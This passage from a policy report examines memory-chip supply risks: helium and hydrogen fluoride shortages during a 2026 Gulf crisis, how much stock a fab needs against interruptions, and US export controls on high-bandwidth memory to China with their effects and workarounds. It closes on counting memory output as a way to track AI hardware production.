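Forecasts in March differed widely. The credit-rating agency Fitch warned that chipmakers might have to pay more and choose which products to keep making if the helium shortage outlasted their stocks (bne IntelliNews' *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry*). Hutcheson (2026), in *The Iran War's Helium disconnect*, expected almost no effect on chip sales because the industry's supply managers had always reacted quickly. SK hynix said that it had several sources and enough stock and that there was "almost no chance"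 of an effect, but it gave no quantities.

The more optimistic forecasts have held up so far. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) quotes Sophia Hayes, a chemistry professor at Washington University in St. Louis, who in November had not heard of any company shutting a plant. Polar has three suppliers, and only one had limited its deliveries. Luck also helped, because the market had a large surplus when the war began, according to Scientific American. But memory makers do not publish how many wafers they process, so a small loss of output could have gone unnoticed in a year of record prices.

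By October the spot price of helium had tripled, to between $600 and $1,200 per thousand cubic feet, according to the Chinese financial news report *美伊冲突以来，氦气价格已翻三倍* (财联社, 2026). Suppliers were drawing on gas stored in underground caverns. American exports had risen 70 percent since the war began, and by July the United States was the leading source of helium and other noble gases for South Korea, Taiwan and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026).

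Switching to American helium solved the immediate problem but created a new dependence, which Wang (2026) warned about in the headline of *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*. According to 财联社, most American helium comes from a single plant in Wyoming, so an accident there would now hurt Asian fabs much more than it would have in 2025.

Some Qatari production and shipping resumed in the second half of 2026, at far below normal levels. Qatar's energy minister said on December 5 that the damaged gas-processing units at Ras Laffan would restart by mid-2029, ahead of schedule (Cabral, 2026, *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule*). A fab's stock can cover a few months of the shortfall, and long-term contracts with other suppliers have to cover the rest.

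#### Sulphur and hydrogen fluoride

The same crisis also affected fabs in a less obvious way, through the supply of sulphur. More than 40 percent of the world's sulphur comes from the Middle East, mostly as a by-product of oil and gas. Chemical companies turn sulphur into sulphuric acid, then react the acid with fluorspar to make hydrogen fluoride. A fab in Icheon buys its hydrogen fluoride from a Korean company, which buys its raw material from China, but the supply still depends on sulphur shipped through the Strait of Hormuz.

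格隆汇's *氟化工，全线飙涨* (2026) reports that prices rose along this chain between the start of 2026 and July: sulphur by nearly 80 percent, anhydrous hydrogen fluoride by about 40 percent, and the purified chip-grade acid by 20 to 30 percent. Sulphuric acid's share of the cost of making anhydrous hydrogen fluoride rose from 30 percent to more than half.

The source is an investment site with an incentive to make chemical shares sound attractive, but these numbers are consistent with each other. Suppose a batch of anhydrous hydrogen fluoride used to cost $100, including $30 for sulphuric acid. If the acid's share rose to half the total while the other costs stayed at $70, the batch would now cost $140, an increase of 40 percent.

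For a memory maker, losing access to the acid would be far worse than paying 30 percent more for it. Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC were reportedly rushing to buy extra acid by mid-2026. 格隆汇 estimates that a new plant for the purest grade would take two to three years to build and another two to three years to pass chipmakers' tests.

A company can move faster if it already has a plant. In June 2026 SK hynix approved hydrofluoric acid from ENF Technology, another Korean company, and planned to use it on its main DRAM lines after a trial of one to two weeks (钛媒体's *韩国ENF Technology已向SK海力士交付首批半导体级氢氟酸*). This protects SK hynix against a fire at one of its other acid suppliers, but it will do little in a dispute with China if ENF gets its raw material there, as most Korean purifiers do.

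### Why many small risks add up

Each of these interruptions involved a material that costs a fab very little, and a planner could not easily have guessed in advance which one would fail. The chance that something will fail is much easier to estimate. Suppose a fab has 300 essential inputs and each has a 0.5 percent chance per year of an interruption long enough to stop production. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one stoppage in a year is:

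1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78 percent

If every input also had a second, unconnected source that could meet the fab's full needs, the chance would be:

1 − (1 − 0.005²)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7 percent

Even this figure is slightly too high, because it counts two failures in the same year as a stoppage, although one might end before the other begins.

The second result depends almost entirely on the two sources failing independently. If just a tenth of each source's risk comes from a cause that would disable both, each input has a 0.05 percent chance of losing both sources to that cause, on top of the tiny chance of two separate failures. The chance of a stoppage somewhere in the fab then rises from 0.7 percent to about 14 percent. A planner therefore gains more from finding the shared causes than from adding a third supplier exposed to them.

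Shared causes can be physical, such as a mine, a port or a power grid. They can also be political, in which case one failure can set off another. On July 10, 2026, China temporarily banned helium exports to protect its own users (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East*). China's gas plants were undamaged and far from Ras Laffan, but a fab that had chosen Qatar and China as its two helium sources would still have lost both within five months.

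A different problem arises when one event affects several inputs. If the 300 inputs fell into ten groups of 30, and everything in a group always failed together, the yearly chance of a stoppage would be only about 5 percent (1 − 0.995¹⁰). But the fab would lose 30 inputs at once, and the engineers who qualify replacements would have 30 urgent jobs. The Hormuz crisis was a mild example, since it tightened supplies of helium and hydrogen fluoride in the same months. A company that plans for each material separately can easily count on the same engineers, ships or emergency budget more than once.

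### How much stock to hold

The stock a fab needs depends on how long the interruption lasts and how much of the material it can get elsewhere:

Days of stock = days of interruption × (1 − share replaced)

If an interruption lasts 120 days and other suppliers can replace 40 percent of normal use from the first day, the fab needs 120 × 0.6 = 72 days of stock. If the replacement supplies take 30 days to arrive, the fab needs 30 days of stock for the wait and 90 × 0.6 = 54 days of stock for the remaining 90 days, a total of 84.

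Helium needs a larger stock because it escapes from storage at about 1 percent a day. With that leak, each day of the interruption uses up 0.6 of a day's supply plus 1 percent of whatever is left. The 72 days become:

(0.6 ÷ 0.01) × (e^(0.01 × 120) − 1) ≈ 139 days

A stock of that size would lose about 1.4 days' worth of the fab's helium supply every day, so keeping it full would take more gas than running the fab. Technical Review Middle East calls large stocks of helium impractical for this reason. With a smaller stock, a fab can avoid much of the loss by capturing the escaping gas and piping it to its machines. Suppliers can also hold reserves underground, but the fab has to trust them to release the gas.

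Cost is a weaker limit than it seems. Let M be the fab's yearly spending on an input, h the yearly cost of holding a dollar's worth of stock, V the value of a year's production, and p the yearly chance of losing the whole supply for longer than the stock would last. An extra day of stock costs h × M ÷ 365 a year. On average it saves p × V ÷ 365. It is worth buying when:

p × V > h × M

Suppose a fab's production is worth $10 billion a year, after subtracting the costs it would avoid by stopping, and holding stock costs 10 percent of its value a year. If the fab spends $500 million a year on silicon wafers, an extra day's supply of wafers pays for itself if the yearly chance of such an interruption is above 0.5 percent. For a chemical on which the fab spends $5 million a year, the threshold is 0.005 percent, or once in 20,000 years.

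By this rule, a fab should hold a very large stock of nearly everything cheap. In practice, shelf life and safety limit how much it can store. Some photoresists and precursors expire within months. Hydrofluoric acid keeps well but is dangerous, and the fab needs space and permission to store it. A company can hold more before reaching these limits by keeping part of the stock at the supplier's plant, but an earthquake or export ban there would then cut off the stock along with the supply.

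### Comparing the safeguards

Stocks are only one of five main safeguards, and they do different jobs.

| Safeguard | Cost | How soon it helps | What it can't cover | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | Low for most chemicals, higher for wafers | Immediately | Long interruptions; materials that expire or leak | Silicon wafers, neon, spare parts |
| Second supplier | Tests, and often a higher price on part of the supply | Immediately if approved and able to produce more; otherwise months or years | Loss of a raw material or route that both suppliers use | Precursors, photoresists, hydrofluoric acid, moulding compound |
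| Recycling | Equipment and upkeep, partly repaid by smaller purchases | After months or years of installation | A total loss of supply, since some material always escapes | Helium, neon, water |
| Second fab | Billions of dollars | After five years or more for a new site | Loss of an input that both fabs use | Fires, earthquakes and power failures |
| Agreed rationing | Almost nothing until needed, then lost output | Within days if agreed in advance | The shortage itself | Gases and chemicals with many users |

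A second supplier is usually the best protection against a long interruption, because it can keep delivering after a stock would have run out. The extra cost can be small. If a fab spends $5 million a year on a chemical and buys 30 percent of it from a supplier that charges 10 percent more, it pays an extra $150,000 a year. Regular orders keep the second supplier's product approved and its production line running. But a supplier that normally provides 30 percent may not be able to provide 100 percent when other fabs also need more, so the contract should reserve some extra capacity.

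Recycling helium makes a fab's other supplies of it last longer. If a fab recovers 60 percent of its helium, it has to buy only 40 percent as much, and a tank that used to last 30 days lasts 75. The advantage disappears if the company then saves money by installing a smaller tank. Recycling also leaves less room to cut helium use in a crisis, because the fab has already made the easy cuts.

A second fab in another location also makes memory to sell, so the safeguard costs the maker only the extra expense of building and running the fab there. But a fab that normally runs at full capacity can't take over another fab's work. If one stops, the company keeps only what the other already makes. Spare capacity would protect more of the company's output, but makers are unlikely to leave a fab partly empty while memory is scarce.

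When a shortage cuts output, a memory maker has to choose which products to reduce. If it uses 60 percent of its wafers for ordinary DRAM and 40 percent for HBM, and a gas shortage cuts total output by a fifth, it could reduce both by a fifth, or protect HBM completely and cut ordinary DRAM by a third. Accelerator designers may not be able to count on HBM coming first, because in 2026 a wafer of ordinary DRAM may have earned more than a wafer of HBM. A buyer that wants priority needs it in the contract. Agreements between rival memory makers to share a scarce gas could break competition law unless a government approves them beforehand.

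The safeguards work best together. For example, a fab might get 65 percent of its helium from one country, keep 30 days of stock, and suddenly lose that source. For simplicity, this example ignores leakage.

| Response | How long the fab can run at full output |
|---|---|
| Stock alone | 46 days (30 ÷ 0.65) |
| Stock, and recycling that cuts purchases by a quarter of normal use | 75 days (30 ÷ 0.40) |
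| The same, and a new supplier that provides 20 percent of normal use from day 45 | 105 days |

After 105 days the fab would receive 55 percent of the helium it originally bought but need 75 percent, so it could run at about 73 percent of normal output. The company would then have to ration helium by choosing which products to cut. The stock and the recycling would have given it three and a half months to find another supplier, provided that supplier's gas had already passed testing.

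A fab can't stockpile much piped nitrogen or ultrapure water, so it needs duplicate equipment on site and a reserve of liquid nitrogen. EUV scanners have only one supplier, so the best a memory maker can do is keep spare parts, train its own technicians and preserve a way to print the same layers on older scanners. Printing those layers on older scanners gets harder with each generation of DRAM.

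### What governments do

Governments can pay for protection that companies don't buy for themselves. A stoppage at one fab hurts the phone makers, cloud companies and other businesses that use its memory, and the memory maker has little reason to consider their losses when it decides how much stock to keep.

#### South Korea's supply-chain law

South Korea's main law on supply interruptions took effect in June 2024. It lets the government name materials and products that are essential to the economy, monitor their supply for early signs of trouble, and support companies that find new sources, hold stocks or produce at home. A fund at the state-owned Export-Import Bank of Korea lends to these companies. It could raise up to 5 trillion won, about $3.5 billion, in its first year.

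Loans help a company that has a sound project but can't finance it, though they help less when the imported material will always be cheaper. Borecraft, drawing on Korean trade reports, describes a plant being built in Ulsan that would make 50,000 tonnes of anhydrous hydrogen fluoride a year, roughly half of South Korea's needs. If its acid cost 40 cents more per kilogram than Chinese acid, buyers would pay an extra $20 million a year. Samsung and SK hynix could easily afford that, but a small purifier that competes on price might choose not to pay it. The plant would probably benefit more if the two memory makers promised to buy acid made from Korean material than if it got a cheaper loan.

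The Ulsan plant would move one more step of production to South Korea, but it would also need fluorspar from abroad, and China mines more than half of the world's supply. Fluorspar is easier to stockpile than hydrogen fluoride, however, because it is a stable mineral that can sit in a warehouse for years.

#### Reserves and export bans

The United States took nearly the opposite course on helium. It owned a large underground reserve for decades and sold it in 2024, after Congress decided to save money. Marketplace reports that the Department of Energy added helium to its list of critical materials in October 2026. The listing means that helium is considered important and at high risk of disruption, but it doesn't restore the reserve.

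China began building a helium reserve in 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026). The article also reports that Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial gas company, was about to raise its helium prices by more than 30 percent on average. Filling a reserve during a shortage pushes prices up further, so it would have been cheaper to fill it during the 2025 surplus.

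Reserves help other countries only if the owner shares them. China banned helium exports weeks after it started building its reserve, and Euronews' *US designates helium as critical amid European supply squeeze* (2026) attributes part of Europe's shortage to Russian and Chinese export curbs. Such a ban is rational for each country that imposes one, but if many do, buyers without their own gas fields face a much larger shortage than the original accident caused.

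Other governments subsidise supply or take emergency powers. Japan's economic security law of 2022 supports domestic production and storage of chips and some of their raw materials. The European Union's Chips Act has been in force since September 2023. It allows the Council, which represents the member governments, to declare a chip crisis if the European Commission proposes it. The Commission can then order subsidised fabs to fill the most urgent orders first. That power could redirect finished chips within Europe, but it can't be used on HBM makers, whose fabs are all outside Europe.

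#### Schemes among allies

Several groups of countries have agreed to warn and help one another. The supply-chain agreement of the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a group of 14 countries that includes the United States, Japan and South Korea, took effect in February 2024. A member facing a shortage can call an emergency meeting, which should take place within 15 days. The United States, Japan and South Korea agreed in August 2023 to test a joint early-warning system for critical supplies. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the AI supply chain from minerals to finished hardware, and Japan and South Korea were among the first to sign.

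A warning is useful to a government or company that can still act on it. Two extra weeks of warning would be enough to book a shipment of helium before prices rose, but not to approve a new acid. Warnings can also start a rush to buy, in which the largest companies fill their tanks and leave nothing for smaller ones.

None of these schemes obliges a member to send materials to another. Oil importers in the International Energy Agency have gone much further: they must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of their net imports and have agreed on rules for releasing them together. Copying this for chipmaking would be harder because a fab uses hundreds of separately approved materials, whereas oil comes in a few standard products. It could work for a short list of simple gases and minerals, such as neon, fluorspar and, with underground storage, helium.

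The countries would have to agree in advance how to divide the helium. South Korea would probably want it divided according to chip production, while countries with few fabs might prefer to put hospitals first, since MRI scanners also need it. Asian chipmakers found extra American helium in 2026 without such an agreement, but it helped that the market had a surplus when the crisis began.

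## Restricting who can obtain advanced memory

Japan's 2019 export controls disrupted South Korea's supply of one chipmaking chemical for about six months. The United States has used the same kind of power against China for much longer. Since December 2024, it has tried to slow Chinese production of AI accelerators by denying China both finished HBM and the tools to make it.

### What a government can ban

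A government that wants to limit another country's AI hardware through memory has four main options.

| What it bans | Who feels it | How soon it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished HBM | Accelerator designers | When their stocks run out | Buyers can stockpile before the ban |
| Accelerators containing HBM | Data centres | At once, for new purchases | Users can rent computing power abroad |
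| Tools for making HBM | Memory makers | After a year or more | Tools already installed keep working |
| Parts and servicing for those tools | Memory makers | Within weeks or months | The target learns to do its own repairs |

A government that wants to keep HBM from another country has to ban exports of both HBM and accelerators, because otherwise the country's designers could buy HBM to build their own accelerators, or its data centres could import finished ones with HBM inside. Banning both gives the country's own memory makers customers who cannot buy HBM elsewhere, so the government also has to restrict those makers' access to manufacturing tools.

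Cutting off servicing can work fastest, as Hanmi's dispute with SK hynix suggested. The threat weakens once a government has used it, because the targeted country trains technicians and stockpiles parts.

### The US rule of December 2024

The main American rule on HBM is *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Department of Commerce that runs export controls, issued it on December 2, and exporters had to follow the HBM provisions from December 31.

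An exporter needs a licence to send HBM to China, Macau or any other place under a US arms embargo if the memory's bandwidth density is above 2:

Bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

A stack 11 millimetres square has an area of 121 square millimetres, so it crosses the threshold at 242 gigabytes per second. An HBM4 stack delivers about 2,800 gigabytes per second, which would give a density of 23 gigabytes per second per square millimetre on the same footprint. A fast graphics-memory chip that delivers 128 gigabytes per second from a 168-square-millimetre package has a density of 0.8. Every HBM stack in production in late 2024 was above the threshold.

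The bureau used bandwidth density, or bandwidth per unit area, because designers could have evaded a limit on bandwidth alone by replacing each large stack with several small ones. A stack with half the area and half the bandwidth has the same density. The threshold also applies to stacked DRAM that doesn't follow the industry's HBM standard.

Most HBM never enters the United States, so the restriction relies on the foreign direct product rule. Under it, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. SK hynix and Samsung use American machines, so they need an American licence to ship HBM from South Korea to China.

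By default, the bureau refuses a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, and approves one for other companies' operations there. Chinese-owned buyers in third countries need a licence too. HBM already packaged with a processor falls under the separate rules on AI chips.

American and allied companies can send older, slower HBM with a density below 3.3 to packaging plants in China without a licence if the chip's designer bought it directly and the finished chip stays below the AI chip limits. A plant that doesn't belong to an American or allied company must return the finished packages to the exporter, who counts the HBM units inside. The exporter must investigate any discrepancy above 1 percent before shipping more. A separate temporary licence lets companies from outside China use Chinese plants for some steps in making products for use elsewhere, but its coverage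 of HBM ends on December 31, 2026.

The rule also covers the tools that turn DRAM into HBM. One entry describes machines that etch the holes for the vertical connections. It covers machines that make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute and with less than 2 percent variation. Another entry covers machines that expose the bottoms of those connections after thinning.

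The bureau warned suppliers to investigate before repairing or upgrading a machine that may have reached its owner without a licence. It also put software keys under the same controls as the machines they unlock. A plant that needs a new key each year could therefore lose the use of a machine it already owns.

### Changes since then

The United States has changed its controls repeatedly, and not always in the same direction.

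| Date | What the US government did | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Widened the definition of advanced DRAM | Tools |
| April to August 2025 | Required licences for Nvidia's H20, an accelerator for the Chinese market, then began granting them | Accelerators |
| September to November 2025 | Extended restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, then suspended the change for a year | Sales to those affiliates |
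| End of 2025 | Replaced standing permissions for Korean-owned plants in China with annual licences | Tools and parts |
| January 2026 | Began reviewing some accelerator sales to China case by case | Accelerators |
| June 2026 | Confirmed that chip licence rules follow Chinese-owned companies worldwide | Accelerators |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote use of accelerators and required licences for five more countries | Accelerators |

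The December 2024 rule defined advanced DRAM as having memory cells smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. These limits came from a theoretical industry roadmap and excluded some chips that the Bureau of Industry and Security meant to control. In January 2025, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected this mistake by changing the limits to 0.0026 square micrometres and 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. It also added any die with more than 3,000 vertical connections, which directly covers HBM dies. Controls on foreign-made tools now apply to every plant in China that makes advanced DRAM, even if its owner is not on the US list of restricted companies.

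The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) announced a suspension of the affiliates rule that was due to end on November 9, 2026, unless the bureau extended it. Exporters need to check whether the rule is still suspended, because that determines whether they can sell to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for accelerators up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. The rule limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half of what the company ships to American users. A shipment of 100,000 H200s, with 141 gigabytes of HBM each, would bring China 14.1 million gigabytes of HBM that it could not buy as separate stacks. Chinese data centres would benefit, but Chinese accelerator designers would still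 lack HBM and would face a strong foreign competitor.

The June guidance addressed exporters' uncertainty about the rule for Chinese companies' foreign branches. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that the uncertainty began in May 2025, when the bureau said it would not enforce a broader regulation that had incorporated the rule.

The November 2026 rule is about who uses the hardware. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for accelerators going to any data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for many accelerator shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them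 on. The data-centre restriction doesn't cover separate HBM stacks, presumably because a data centre can't use them until they are packaged with a processor. The older HBM controls remain in force.

### Why the rule depends on a few companies and their governments

An export ban is easier to enforce when there are few sellers. The bureau has only three HBM makers to watch, and all of them sell mainly to a few large customers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the same concentration as a reason to think inspectors could monitor AI chip production.

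The United States can't enforce an HBM ban through its own companies alone. If only Micron obeyed, Chinese buyers could still turn to SK hynix and Samsung, which earn about 82 percent of HBM revenue. Those two companies have reason to comply because the foreign direct product rule applies to them and they depend on American machines. American officials still need South Korean customs records, inspections and prosecutions to catch companies that lie about where HBM is going. Lee (2026) makes a similar point about chip strategy as a whole in the title *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*.

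Cooperating with export restrictions currently costs South Korea fairly little, because the three HBM makers can sell all they produce even without Chinese orders. In a glut, a Chinese order could keep a production line running, and the two South Korean makers would have more reason to press Seoul and Washington for exemptions.

A ban on chipmaking tools needs more countries to take part. If American companies stopped selling an etching machine but a Japanese company kept selling an equivalent, a Chinese plant would lose little more than time. Japan added advanced chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023, nine months after the first big American controls. According to the bureau, the Netherlands controlled the same equipment in September 2024. In the meantime, Chinese memory makers could keep buying some of these machines.

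The bureau also claims authority over foreign tools that contain American-made chips or chips made with American equipment. It presumes that any tool with a chip in it qualifies. Japan, the Netherlands and other countries with their own controls are largely exempt, but South Korea is not. This matters because South Korean companies make many of the bonding machines that stack HBM.

China can restrict technology too. *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing* (Downing, 2026) describes a draft rule that would require a Chinese licence to export a method of bonding flash-memory wafers. Samsung and SK hynix have reportedly agreed to license patents for this method from YMTC, China's main flash-memory maker. The draft also covers some DRAM technology, but not finished chips. Beijing could use such a rule to penalise the Korean companies for cooperating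 with Washington.

### Korean-owned plants in China

Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an. SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. Neither company makes HBM in China, but their plants there use American machines, so the tool controls would have affected them as much as Chinese-owned fabs if the US government had not made special arrangements.

In 2023 the Department of Commerce widened Validated End User status, a standing permission that let SK hynix receive American equipment without a separate licence for each shipment. The department revoked that status at the end of 2025 and replaced it with annual licences that limit quantities, according to *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026). Samsung's plant went through the same change. The new licences allow equipment to keep the plants running, but not to upgrade their technology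 or expand their capacity.

The difference between maintaining a plant and expanding it is not always clear. SK hynix wanted to put machines in an existing, empty cleanroom at Dalian. American officials saw this as a possible expansion and held up the licences, as AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026) reported in November. Solidigm, the SK hynix subsidiary that had counted on revenue from Dalian, dropped its planned New York fabs a month later.

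In *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan*, Ma (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who argue that American controls are cutting off funding for American factories. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in that conclusion. The argument is consistent with how Solidigm planned to pay for the fabs, though the stalled licences may not have been its only reason for dropping the project.

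*Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung and SK Hynix are raising equipment spending at their Chinese flash-memory plants through 2027 and upgrading existing lines. This is hard to reconcile with licences that exclude upgrades, unless the companies are using equipment approved under earlier permissions or bought from suppliers outside American control.

The Wuxi plant matters more for HBM. If its machines fall too far behind, SK hynix will have to make more of its ordinary DRAM in South Korea, where that DRAM would compete with HBM for cleanroom space. A control aimed at China could then reduce the supply of HBM to everyone else.

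### How much the controls have slowed China

Chinese companies bought large amounts of HBM before the ban. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei, China's leading accelerator designer, had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks, mostly from Samsung. Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million accelerators, or two years of production at 800,000 a year. TechInsights took apart some 910Cs in 2025 and found older HBM from Samsung and SK hynix, as one would expect if Huawei was using its stockpile. Continued 910C production in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the ban failed.

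When the stock runs out, China's supply will depend mainly on CXMT, its largest DRAM maker. CXMT has done well in ordinary memory. It almost doubled its share of the DRAM market in a year, partly because of the shortage and because larger rivals moved wafers to HBM.

CXMT's HBM is much further behind. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026) reports that the company is making small amounts of HBM3E and sent engineering samples in October to Cambricon and to Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head. Yields are 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK hynix. SK hynix began volume production of HBM3E in March 2024, so CXMT is at least two and a half years behind. Its customers also still have to test and approve the product.

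At those yields, CXMT has to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many units as SK hynix for each one that works. HBM already takes about three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM at the leading makers. If CXMT's designs are otherwise similar, its HBM takes 7 to 10 times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM. CXMT therefore gives up a large amount of ordinary DRAM, which it could sell at record prices, for each wafer it uses for HBM. The Chinese government may want the HBM badly enough to cover the lost revenue.

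Estimates of how far memory limits Chinese accelerators are rough. In 2025 SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 Ascend 910Cs. That now looks too high, because *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was nevertheless shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. The memory could come from old stock, a Chinese maker's early output or illegal imports.

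*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) puts Huawei's production capacity at 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and cites a forecast of 2.2 percent in 2027. Huawei's capacity could still grow over those two years, by about two-thirds if Nvidia's quadrupled. Memory is only one cause of the gap. Chinese fabs also can't buy EUV scanners and have trouble making enough advanced processors, and more HBM increases accelerator output only if there are processors to pair it with.

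Prices offer some evidence that memory has become scarce. *Kína trükkös módszerrel kerüli meg a HBM-tilalmat* (2026), an article on the small Hungarian site HardverFokusz.hu, reports that the price of a smuggled unit of HBM3E rose from a few hundred dollars to $4,000 in a year. At that price, the memory for an accelerator with eight stacks would cost $32,000. Ordinary DRAM also became more expensive, but Gartner forecast that its price would only triple. If the Hungarian figures are even roughly right, the general shortage explains only part of the increase for Chinese buyers.

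Taken together, the evidence suggests that the ban did little in its first year and began to hurt in 2026 as stocks ran down.

### Do controls speed up Chinese production?

Critics reply that the controls will create the competitor they are meant to prevent. Cambricon and T-Head would have little reason to test HBM with a 25 percent yield if they could buy from SK hynix. Under the controls, CXMT has customers who will help it find faults and will buy an inferior product. If the ban led CXMT to make four times as much HBM than it would have otherwise, its costs would be 36 percent lower (1 − 0.8²) at the learning rate Irwin and Klenow found for DRAM.

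Two broader findings support the critics. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, past export controls had limited long-run success in stopping technology from spreading. Akimitsu compares mineral reserves with mining and refining, and finds that countries' dominance came mostly from investment rather than geology. This is even clearer for HBM, which depends on factories and skills that another country can develop with enough time and money.

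The bureau answers that Chinese leaders have sought an "independent and controllable" chip industry for decades, so selling China HBM would not have ended the effort. China would probably have used the imported memory to build accelerators while CXMT kept developing its own.

Whether a ban on finished HBM ends up helping CXMT depends on the tool controls. The ban raises demand for CXMT's product, while the tool controls limit how well CXMT can meet it. If the controls hold, guaranteed customers won't help CXMT much, because it can't buy the machines to serve them. If Chinese toolmakers can replace the missing machines within a few years, the HBM ban will have given them and CXMT a protected market. CXMT's low yields suggest the tool controls are working for now, although any company would struggle with its first attempt at HBM3E.

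CXMT may also try a different product. Sohail (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions*, reports that the company is turning to customised 3D DRAM because it can't get the tools for HBM. The bureau had partly anticipated this in its December 2024 rule, which covers machines that coat memory capacitors more than 200 times as deep as they are wide, a shape the bureau associates with 3D DRAM.

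### Ways round the controls

Smuggling is one of three broad ways around a ban on HBM. Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* describes restricted memory still reaching China from South Korea. The amounts are unknown, but the high reported price suggests they fall well short of demand.

Companies can also rent computing power in another country without any hardware entering China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives this as the reason for the November 2026 rule. The rule will be harder to enforce than controls on HBM, because there are far more data centres than memory makers and a customer can hide who owns it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that export controls assume governments can verify who uses a chip after its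 sale, detect diversion through other countries and prevent access through the cloud, but the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

The third way is to use less HBM. Designers can use graphics memory or ordinary DRAM, which are slower but much easier to buy, and spread a model over more processors, which uses more electricity. Developers can also write software that moves less data. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls raised costs and uncertainty for Chinese developers, who responded with more efficient models and better software.

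### Signs that a control is failing

Most of the available signs have an innocent explanation as well, so a government would need several of them.

| Sign | Why it suggests failure | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The price of smuggled HBM falls towards the legal price | Supply is catching up with demand | Chinese designers have too few processors to use the memory |
| Chinese accelerator output exceeds what known stocks and CXMT could support | HBM is arriving from somewhere else | The original stock was larger than estimated |
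| A third country imports more HBM than its packaging plants can use | Traders may be passing it on | A new plant is building up stock |
| CXMT's yields approach 70 percent | The tool controls no longer hold it back | CXMT gets more from tools it bought before the ban |
| Chinese companies use far more computing power than China has hardware for | They are renting it abroad | More efficient software makes their use look larger |

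Taking accelerators apart would provide the clearest evidence. Markings on a memory die can identify its maker and design, and sometimes its approximate production date. Finding a Korean die made after December 2024 in a new Huawei accelerator would show that HBM had got past the ban. If CXMT had made the die, it would have come from Chinese production rather than smuggling, and stricter customs checks would not stop that supply.

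## Counting memory to track how much AI hardware is made

Judging whether a country has more accelerators than its known memory could support requires counting that memory. The three large HBM makers already keep most of the records needed. An inspector with access to these records could calculate the maximum number of new accelerators that the makers' output could support, without blocking any sales.

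### Why hardware is easier to govern than software

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that governments can influence AI through hardware more easily than through data, algorithms or trained models. They based this on three properties:

- Hardware is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a lot of power.
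- It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost.
- It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips, and each chip has a known speed, memory capacity and memory bandwidth.

Sastry and colleagues added that a concentrated supply chain strengthens all three, because inspectors have fewer factories to watch, governments have fewer sellers to persuade, and there are fewer sets of records to add up. New suppliers also can't appear quickly. Sastry and colleagues mainly used Nvidia, TSMC and ASML as examples, but the argument also applies to memory, which has three main makers.

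HBM is easy to quantify because every stack has a fixed number of gigabytes, but it is only detectable while it is being made. A DRAM fab that draws hundreds of megawatts is easy to detect. A finished stack is about 11 millimetres square and less than a millimetre thick, and would weigh about 0.2 grams if it were solid silicon. A quarter of a million stacks would weigh about 55 kilograms and fit in a car, so counting has to start before they leave the plant.

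Counting HBM tracks AI hardware better than counting processor wafers because HBM has few uses outside AI. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 90 percent of the world's HBM for their accelerators but only about 10 percent of TSMC's advanced processor wafers. Most of the other wafers became chips for phones, PCs and other products, so a count of wafers would be a poor measure of AI hardware production.

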